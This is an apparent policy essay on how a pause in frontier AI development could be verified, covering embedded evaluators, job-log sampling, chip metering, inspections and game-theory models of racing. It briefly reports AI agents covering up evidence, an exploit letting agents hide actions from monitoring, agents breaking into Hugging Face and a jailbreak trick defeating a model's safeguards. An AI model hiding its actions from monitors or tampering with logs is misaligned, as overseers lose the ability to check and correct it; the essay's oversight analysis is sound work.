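| Capability has stopped rising | Test scores of released and unreleased models | Keep the best model from the testers, or train it to underperform |

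A job is a piece of work that a person or an AI agent sends to a group of chips. The job log records who sent it, when it ran and on which chips.

### Why capability research is the hardest to detect

A frontier training run is too big to hide from anyone with access to the company's records. Training Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. The chips in such a run also exchange results constantly, which leaves a distinctive pattern in the network traffic. An electricity meter alone is less informative. A reading near zero means the chips are idle, but a high reading doesn't show whether they are training a model or doing other work, since serving customers also uses a lot of power.

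Capability research is harder to recognize from chip activity than a frontier training run. For example, someone might ask an AI agent to find out why one training method works better than another. The agent reads old results, writes some code and runs a six-hour test on 16 chips. In the chips' activity, the reading and writing look the same as helping a customer fix a program, and the test is far too small to count as a frontier training run. A thousand of these tests would use 96,000 chip-hours, which is less than an hour of total capacity for a company with 100,000 chips. An inspector who counted only large runs would report that development had stopped, even while the company worked out most of the training recipe for its next model.

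Even training can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of the time attempting tasks, and the chips' activity then resembles what happens when the model answers customers' requests. To recognise capability research, an auditor has to know who asked for the work, what they wanted and what they did with the result. Staff account histories help with this, because an auditor can use them to check whether an engineer who has supposedly moved to security work still edits the training code every day.

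Test scores measure capability more directly, but they are imprecise, and the result depends on which models the testers compare. METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9 times when it looked only at Anthropic's models, but 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Flat scores would not prove that research had stopped, since a developer could save new methods for later.

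### Embedded evaluators

People inside the company can check much of this, and in October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to an outside team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

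METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can then tell the public what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the removal. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

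To check a pause with this access, the evaluators could:

1. Read the plan for the next training run, including older versions of the plan.
2. List every group of chips large enough to carry it out.
3. Compare the job logs for those chips with the plan each week.
4. Interview the engineers who would run the training.
5. Publish whether the run has started.

The access still falls short of what many employees have. Tools like those a risk assessment team uses may not include the ones used by the people who design the training. Mowshowitz thinks the promise of employee-like access has not been fully met in practice, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect and finds full access expensive and annoying.

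Others doubt that six people are enough. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of practice to draw on. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. That is a serious problem if METR has to judge every risk at Anthropic, but six people could certainly find out whether one large training run has begun.

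METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat, so it had different terms. METR could list which kinds of important evidence Anthropic had redacted, so readers know how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

OpenAI allowed less access in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws they found in its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified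 this. METR and Redwood both expect more openness in future reviews, and OpenAI has since promised to admit embedded evaluators.

### How many jobs an auditor has to read

A frontier company runs too many jobs for evaluators to read them all. Evaluators can read a random sample, provided the company hands over the full list before it learns which jobs they will pick. For each job in the sample, they read the code, instructions and results, and decide whether the job broke the rule.

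If a share p of all jobs breaks the rule and the auditor reads n of them, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose one job in a thousand is forbidden capability research. Each job the auditor draws has a 99.9% chance of being permitted, so the chance that 1,000 of them are all permitted is 0.999^1000, or 37%. The auditor therefore has a 63% chance of finding at least one violation. Drawing 3,000 jobs raises that chance to 95%.

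| Share of jobs that break the rule | 1,000 jobs read | 3,000 jobs read | 30,000 jobs read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

Six evaluators working full time could check 3,000 jobs in a little over four weeks, at 20 minutes a job. If all 3,000 comply with the rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one job in a thousand breaks it. But a company that runs a million jobs a month could still be running almost 1,000 forbidden ones, which might be enough for a research team.

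Auditors who worry about large violations can sample random chip-hours instead of random jobs. A sample of 60 chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including a secret project that used 5% of the company's compute. This method would miss most small experiments, so a careful auditor would sample jobs too.

These figures assume that the log is complete and the labels are correct. If reviewers mistake half of the forbidden jobs for safety work, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 3,000 jobs falls from 95% to 78%. If the company removes the forbidden jobs before it hands over the log, the chance is zero.

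An auditor can check for jobs missing from a company's logs by comparing the logged chip-hours with the total available. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs account for 70 million, the other two million may be repairs and idle time, or they may be more than 20,000 of the six-hour tests described above. The auditor can work out the total from sales records and electricity bills, so the company cannot easily falsify it.

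AI agents could tamper with the logs too. In an October update, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. In the OpenAI pilot, the evaluators found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Developers should therefore send a copy of every log entry to a separate system that neither agents nor researchers can alter.

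### Checks built into chips and data centres

Chips could supply evidence that does not depend on the company's own records. The simplest check is on their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. This can expose smuggled chips, but it doesn't show what they are being used for. Amodei supports a Chip Security bill whose original 2025 version would have required exported AI chips to have some form of location check.

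Metering would go further by having a protected part of the chip count its calculations, record how much data it exchanged with other chips, sign the totals with a secret key and send them to an inspector. Heavy traffic among thousands of chips would suggest a large training run. The inspector could also choose part of a job the company had declared, rerun it on trusted chips and compare the results. Metering would give weak evidence about capability research, since an agent that plans experiments produces the same kind of totals as one that answers customers.

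A chip's owner can also try to open the chip, disable its meter or feed the meter false data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore relies at first on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, while governments develop mechanisms that resist tampering. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes, provide hardware for testing them and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends prize competitions. These recommendations, from the second half of 2026, suggest that the technology is not ready.

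Physical inspection needs no new chips. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records, check how the racks are connected and put seals on equipment that should stay idle. They can also make surprise visits to check for changes. The main obstacle is getting permission, because inspectors who examine the machines closely may also learn the owner's secrets.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

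An engineer who knows why a job ran can report a violation that no meter would detect. Whistleblowers are especially useful for catching mislabelled research, because someone has to choose the false label and others have to work with it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law, but it may not protect someone who reveals that a company has broken a voluntary waiting period. IFP wants Congress to include whistleblower protections in a law on automated AI research.

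Tips from whistleblowers are also unpredictable. Staff may report nothing because the company is complying, or because they own valuable shares and prefer to keep quiet. Silence is therefore poor evidence of compliance. Whistleblowing works best when an evaluator can check the accusation against the logs.

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared data centres using satellite images, equipment purchases, intercepted messages and informants. They already use these methods for other purposes, but IFP recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI compute without their help, and improve their analysis of foreign AI development. Intelligence findings are often secret, which makes it hard to convince the public or an ally that somebody has cheated.

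| Tool | Readiness at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | In use at Anthropic since October; OpenAI has completed a pilot |
| Log audits | Companies keep logs, but they have no shared procedure for letting outsiders sample them |
| Location checks on chips | Feasible, but they need a legal requirement to become universal |
| Metering on chips | Research and prototypes |
| Data-centre inspection | Possible now where the owner agrees; no US–China agreement provides for it |
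| Whistleblowers | Available now, with incomplete legal protection |
| National intelligence | Useful for finding large sites, weak on what the chips are doing |

### Inside one company: Anthropic's delay

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know whether the company moved its training run from November to January. All the evidence comes from Anthropic. It never published the original date, outsiders will not be able to see the run begin, and the company alone decides whether its security and alignment work is good enough to go ahead.

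The one useful piece of public evidence is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay the main training of a new model for more than a month, to protect its weights against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that the schedule changed in some way. But the statement includes no dates that outsiders can check.

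METR's embedded team could probably settle most of the question. It would need to see the training plan from before the decision, which chips Anthropic had reserved for November, and the job logs up to January. It could also check the staff transfers that Amodei describes. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to compliance, safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are moving. Their accounts would show what they now work on.

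The hardest part is establishing why the run is late. Large projects are often delayed, and a company could present a delay caused by problems with its data or chips as a safety measure. Only documents from before the decision to delay can rule this out. An evaluator who found such documents could publish a short statement that Anthropic had planned the run for November, that the run was technically ready, and that it had not begun by a given date in January. The statement would not reveal how Anthropic trains its models.

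The objection is therefore correct about what the public can verify today, but the remedy takes little effort. The 14-day waiting period needs closer checks because it exempts safety work. An evaluator could begin with a list of every account that had access to the model during those two weeks, then read a random sample of the model's jobs.

A rival that confirmed the postponement would also need an audit of Anthropic's smaller experiments to know whether the company was still making progress.

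### Between companies

Competing companies can all let in the same evaluator, since they can't send their own engineers to inspect each other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers a partial precedent. For that pilot exercise on the risks of AI agents inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. During a pause, a common evaluator could apply one definition of a training run to all four companies and publish only whether each had kept to the limit, without revealing to competitors how it trains its models.

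This would address OpenAI's complaint that it paused in September without knowing what other laboratories were doing. But it would cover only companies that take part. A fifth company that refused could continue without the others seeing its work, and the other four would have to decide how long to wait for it.

Companies worry that evaluators will leak their secrets to rivals. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only a closed group within METR may see. The levels apply to METR's relationships with laboratories as well as to technical data. This lowers the chance that someone reveals one company's methods while discussing another's.

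The evaluator can also be hacked. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. An organisation that stored the training secrets of four frontier companies would be a better target for spies than any one of them. Evaluators should therefore leave the data at the companies and take away only their conclusions.

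Rivals will believe an evaluator only if it is independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. METR took no payment for its acceleration study, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. In the six months to August, METR raised commitments of about $71 million from funders. It still relies on AI companies' goodwill for access. Amodei's proposed law would remove that dependence by requiring companies to accept embedded evaluators.

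### Between states

Governments have less reason to trust a shared evaluator, and more to hide. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) mentions reports that half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. The United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read the job logs of such a company, and China would similarly object to inspections of its own laboratories.

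A treaty would therefore probably start with counting chips. Each country would declare its data centres, inspectors would compare the declared chips with manufacturers' records, and governments would track new chips from the factory. Counting is easier because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced processors. But the count has to be very accurate. If a country owned five million chips and inspectors could account for 98% of them, the missing 100,000 would be about enough to train another Astra.

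How easily a secret site could escape notice depends on its size. These figures use H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, and the limit of 10^24 operations from MIRI's draft agreement:

| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours |

A site with 100,000 chips needs a power supply that satellites and electricity records could reveal. A site with 1,000 chips uses about as much power as a hospital and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. It would still exceed the draft's limit in less than two weeks. Repeating one of today's largest training runs there would take more than 30 years, but the danger is that its owners could use it to develop more efficient methods, or to run AI agents that look for them.

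Several weak detection methods can be effective in combination. If satellite images, equipment purchases and informants each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret site, the combined chance would be 78%, provided the three were independent. A government that hid its chips inside an existing military base could defeat the first two. It would still need skilled researchers to keep quiet, and a treaty could give inspectors the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice. Refusing such a visit would itself be a warning sign, although not proof.

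Inspections also create a risk of espionage. Inspectors might steal model weights, learn about military projects or find weaknesses in a data centre's security. Governments can limit this risk by letting inspectors count chips and examine cables without seeing the data, and by having both sides test the measuring equipment before anyone uses it. But hiding the data also makes it harder for inspectors to tell what the chips are doing.

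The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline lets each government report an accident but not check the other's data centres. IFP recommends that the two countries use their AI dialogue to prepare verification measures before they decide whether to slow down. They could start by testing inspection methods on a data centre that contains no secrets. An agreement that relied on those methods could cover frontier training runs first. A few dozen researchers using existing models and a small hidden cluster would still be very hard to find unless one of them talked.

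## Whether a slowdown survives competition

Even a developer that could check on all its rivals would have to decide what to do if some refused to slow down. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. This description fits only if the developers fear a catastrophe much less than they want to win.

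### When racing is the best choice

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race for a prize worth 100. All the numbers in this example are invented. If both make the same choice, they split the prize. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. Each developer counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. If both slow down, each can expect 50 minus 5% of 100, or 45. A's result comes first in each cell.

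| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 45, 45 | −10, 70 |
| **A races** | 70, −10 | 20, 20 |

If B slows down, A gets 70 by racing and only 45 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and loses 10 by slowing down. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 20, when each would have gotten 45 if both had slowed down.

The result changes if both developers count a catastrophe as a loss of 300:

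| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 35, 35 | −50, 30 |
| **A races** | 30, −50 | −40, −40 |

Now each developer does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint is stable, because neither gains by breaking it, but a race is stable too. A should slow down only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above two-thirds. With these odds, racing is best whatever the other developer does if a catastrophe counts for less than about 267, and slowing down is best whatever the other does if it counts for more than 400.

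The developers have to share this fear. If A counts a catastrophe as a loss of 500 and B as a loss of 100, A slows down alone and B wins the race. The chance of catastrophe is then 20%, lower than the 30% of an all-out race. People who oppose slowing down alone would dispute the 20% figure, because the less worried developer wins.

Verification can make restraint stable even with the payoffs in the first table. If an evaluator catches cheating early enough for the other developer to start racing again, both developers get 20. Undetected cheating brings 70, so honesty is the better choice once the chance of being caught exceeds 50%. Verification can therefore miss almost half of all cheating, but it has to catch the rest in time for the other developer to respond.

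Repeating the choice has a similar effect. Suppose the developers face the first table's choice every six months, and if one cheats, the other races from then on. The cheater gains 25 once and loses 25 in every later round, so restraint is worthwhile if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. Ordinary commercial competition easily meets this condition. Automated AI research may not, because the first developer to automate it fully might leave the others permanently behind, leaving no later round in which to punish it. The threat of retaliation is therefore weakest near the point where supporters want a slowdown.

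### A lead as a budget for safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman replace the choice between slowing and racing with a sliding scale. Each team picks a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions subtract from capability, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

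Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ (delta):

1. If the leader wins with precaution s, the rival can expect (1 − e) × s.
2. The rival could win instead by taking slightly less precaution than s − Δ, and could then expect about s − Δ.
3. The rival has no reason to do this as long as (1 − e) × s is at least s − Δ, which means that s is at most Δ ÷ e.

The most precaution the leader can take in a stable outcome is therefore Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose full precautions would delay the leader by six months and it is three months ahead, so Δ is 0.5. If e is 1, the leader can take only half the precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If e is 0.5, it can take all of them. With a lead of only six weeks, the chance of disaster would be 75% if e is 1 and 50% if e is 0.5.

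The model leaves out treaties and assumes a single winner, so these percentages are not forecasts. But it shows why a lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to slow down, and why hostility between the teams can matter as much as the size of the lead. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue that trust also matters, and that cooperation is easier when developers share the gains and when a company loses little if others break their word.

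### What a delay does to a lead

Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models, most of which anyone can download, trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to this estimate, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often keep their best models internal for longer.

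The measured length of a lab's lead depends heavily on the starting date. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. In this one skill, the gap was about eight months counting from February, when Anthropic first had Mythos, but only four counting from its general release in June.

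The next table assumes that a developer stops all research during a delay while its rivals continue at the same pace it had.

| Lead before the delay | After six weeks | After four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months over an American rival | 1.5 months | 1 month behind |
| 6 months over China (Amodei's low figure) | 4.5 months | 2 months |
| 7 months over China (Epoch AI) | 5.5 months | 3 months |
| 12 months over China (Amodei's high figure) | 10.5 months | 8 months |

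A company with a three-month lead can stop for six weeks and stay ahead, but not for four months. The American lead over China is long enough to outlast either stop, so in delays of this length the more immediate competitive danger comes from other American companies.

A leader that pauses can sometimes regain its old lead. If AI makes the leader's research twice as fast and a rival's 1.5 times as fast, the rival makes nine weeks of ordinary progress, measured at the pace without AI, during a six-week pause. Once the leader resumes, it gains half a week of ordinary progress on the rival every week, so it needs about four months to restore its old lead. If the rival is equally fast, the leader does not regain the lead it lost.

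Neither of Anthropic's real delays was a complete stop. Constantin quotes Amodei as saying that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That was a lead in products, since Anthropic could still use Mythos to develop its next model.

Postponing the training run affects the next model, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But smaller-scale research continues, and Lifland estimated that the postponement delays AI progress by only two or three days. If he is right, Anthropic's research lead shrinks by much less than six weeks, but the postponement also does little to slow AI development.

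### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work more than once. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. In August, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In September, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Its leaders wrote on 30 November that this had "a real competitive cost", but OpenAI did not quantify it.

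Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company saw early signs of recursive self-improvement. Musk had endorsed Amodei's September essay and Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July statement, but neither act committed xAI or Meta to slow down.

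OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, the same day as Google's latest model. The company evidently stayed at the frontier despite pausing for a few weeks, though the pause may have delayed its next models.

Besides postponing its next main training run, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, as Tech Trenches points out, so it had new products to sell in the meantime.

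Anthropic's training delay caused no obvious financial damage. The company disclosed the delay in its prospectus and warned that safety measures could reduce revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors, but investors still bought $81 billion worth of shares. The sale shows only that investors would accept a delay of this size from a company growing very fast. The 15.9% rise in the share price on the day Amodei's second essay appeared, reported by WPXI, is weaker evidence. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

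Anthropic's caution did not protect its reputation among its critics either. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and more than a hundred people protested against the company.

Competitors have copied some of Anthropic's measures. OpenAI, for example, matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei calls this a race to the top and explains how it works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

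This mechanism probably works better for evaluators than for pauses, because a company can let an evaluator in without falling behind. No one is publicly known to have stopped training because OpenAI did. It is too early to tell whether anyone will follow Anthropic's delay, which most people learned about only on 30 November. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

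Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. A DeepSeek engineer dismissed the idea of pacing AI development because he did not believe OpenAI and Anthropic would leave advanced AI cheap and openly available.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that doesn't want to slow down alone can promise to slow down if others do. Anthropic made such an offer in June, four months after it dropped its pause pledge, and attaches a similar condition to the 60-to-90-day waiting period. In the first payoff table, a verified promise like this rules out the two outcomes in which only one developer slows down. The developers then get 45 each if they both slow down or 20 each if they both race, so both prefer to slow down.

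A slowdown that requires every rival to join gets harder to achieve as the number of rivals grows. Tech Trenches called the June offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of joining, all four would join only 41% of the time. At least three would join 82% of the time, so a promise that allows one rival to stay out is about twice as likely to take effect.

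A company can slow down while a rival keeps going if the rival is far enough behind. A rival six months behind cannot overtake it during a six-week delay. A company could therefore promise a short delay on condition that every rival within three months of it does the same. For a year-long delay, it would need nearly every developer to join, including the Chinese ones.

In September, the lawmakers behind state AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a more permanent arrangement, a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would be able to verify it. The lawmakers did not want it to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments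 could act.

Their one-page statement leaves the terms to the companies. At a minimum, the terms would have to specify what work stops, what evidence lets it resume, and what the other companies may do if one leaves. If one company's departure immediately frees the others from the agreement, each has to worry that another is about to leave. A notice period of, say, 60 days would give the rest time to respond before the race restarted.

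Companies also need a common measure of progress. OpenAI proposes perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time, although it considers them commercially sensitive. The first threshold would then depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

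Perplexity is harder to inflate than a count of AI-written code, but it may miss abilities that a model gains in later training. Publishing perplexity could also backfire. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Companies would therefore do well to publish evidence of their restraint as well as their progress.

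### Antitrust law

American competition law restricts what the companies may agree to. If rivals jointly decided to hold back better products, a court might treat this as an illegal restriction of output, whatever their motives. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

OpenAI recently asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, according to a Wired report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. Congress is considering a bill that would give companies clearer protection when they work together on safety and security. Amodei expects that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

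In September, Altman said the companies could begin to earn the public's confidence without waiting for an exemption or a new law, as Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports. OpenAI now writes a safety case before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, and Altman hopes other laboratories will develop their own versions. He thinks companies most clearly need the government's help with international coordination.

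Both positions are reasonable because they concern different measures. A company can delay its own training, publish its reasons and give an evaluator access without an agreement with any competitor. The legal risk begins when companies agree on a common speed limit or date. An exemption could cover such limits and the exchange of information needed to verify them, while leaving agreements on prices, customers and wages illegal.

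An exemption would only permit an agreement, and a company could still refuse to join, or could leave when it saw an advantage. A law that requires every frontier developer to wait 60 days avoids both problems, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

### Washington and Beijing

The US government has so far treated speed as a national interest. The White House calls its AI plan "Winning the Race". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying the US is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". After Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, called the whole thing a conspiracy.

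His administration is less hostile to oversight. It later reached the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies, and Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to embedding evaluators. Evaluators make a slowdown easier to verify, but the administration has not asked anyone to slow down. That could change, since Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing.

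The companies have asked for more international coordination. In June, Altman and Pachocki proposed an organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them down when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In the following month's statement, employees asked for the US government's support, but not all signatories wanted the government to act first. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, says in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that he would prefer the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

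The United States and China have a hotline for AI incidents and a dialogue, neither of which obliges them to slow down. The dialogue could still affect whether they do. In the second payoff table, each side races if it thinks the other is likely to race, even though both would prefer restraint. If American officials learned through the dialogue that China's leaders were just as afraid of losing control of AI, they would have a better reason to risk slowing down first. But Alex Zhao, an OpenAI scientist, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned in Axios that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

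### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

Opponents of an American slowdown argue that it would pass the lead to less careful developers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, says that only 3 of China's 13 top AI laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards those models do have.

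This is fairly good evidence about misuse, although it comes from a competitor. It is weaker evidence about whether a developer can keep control of its own systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. Anthropic also argues that the Chinese government could use powerful AI for repression and war, a danger that would remain even if Chinese models were perfectly safe.

The reply is that Chinese developers depend heavily on the companies they are chasing. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, a method called distillation. They can also wait until expensive training data gets cheaper, copy published ideas or steal secrets. IFP estimates that American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead,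 and that distillation closes about half of that gap.

Learning from a leader's models helps a follower catch up but not overtake. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap in actual capability might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Mowshowitz likewise doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself.

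IFP's figures give a rough estimate of how much of their lead American companies would lose under a compute limit. A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. Companies that halved their research compute would eventually lose about three months. Cutting research from 60% of their compute to 15% would lose them 6.5 months, and cutting it to 5% would lose them almost 12. Distillation has already erased half of the 13 months, so the cut to 15% would bring Chinese developers level unless they also had less to copy. Without a deal, therefore, only a moderate limit looks acceptable.

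The United States could also try to widen its lead over China. Anthropic thinks tighter export controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Amodei supports three bills in this area: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Mowshowitz also backs them, though he has not studied them in full.

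Distillation may be harder to stop than chip exports. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around these measures. When a model works as a programmer, customers can still see its code and actions, so Chinese companies can train on those and check the results by running the code. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automated AI research.

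Another drawback of export controls is that, while they increase the lead, they may also increase hostility. If they raised the lead, Δ, from 0.5 to 0.75 and hostility, e, from 0.5 to 1, the amount of precaution the leader could take, Δ ÷ e, would fall from 1 to 0.75. Anthropic believes that a large American lead improves the prospects for talks with China. That may be true, but China is more likely to cooperate if it expects the United States to use the lead for safety and not to get further ahead.

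A lead of seven to nine months is shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. A unilateral American slowdown could last that long only if export controls and better security worked very well, or if China also slowed down because it had less to copy.

### The charge that incumbents gain

Some critics think the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect their position. Freedom Bunker summarizes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, as saying that if rules apply only to laboratories with large legal teams, those laboratories will write the rules and "close the club behind them". He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

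The blog Tech Trenches bases a similar charge on timing. Anthropic published its June warning three days after it filed confidentially for its share sale, and its November essay eleven days after trading began. The programmer who writes the blog admits that he cannot prove anyone planned this. Anthropic also releases products and raises money so often that most of its warnings will appear close to a release or a fundraising round.

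A leaked draft bill is stronger evidence. Politico reported in October that Anthropic had been promoting it in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Six weeks after the Politico report, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. By then Anthropic had said it would revise the draft's language on state laws, but its private proposal was clearly weaker than its public one.

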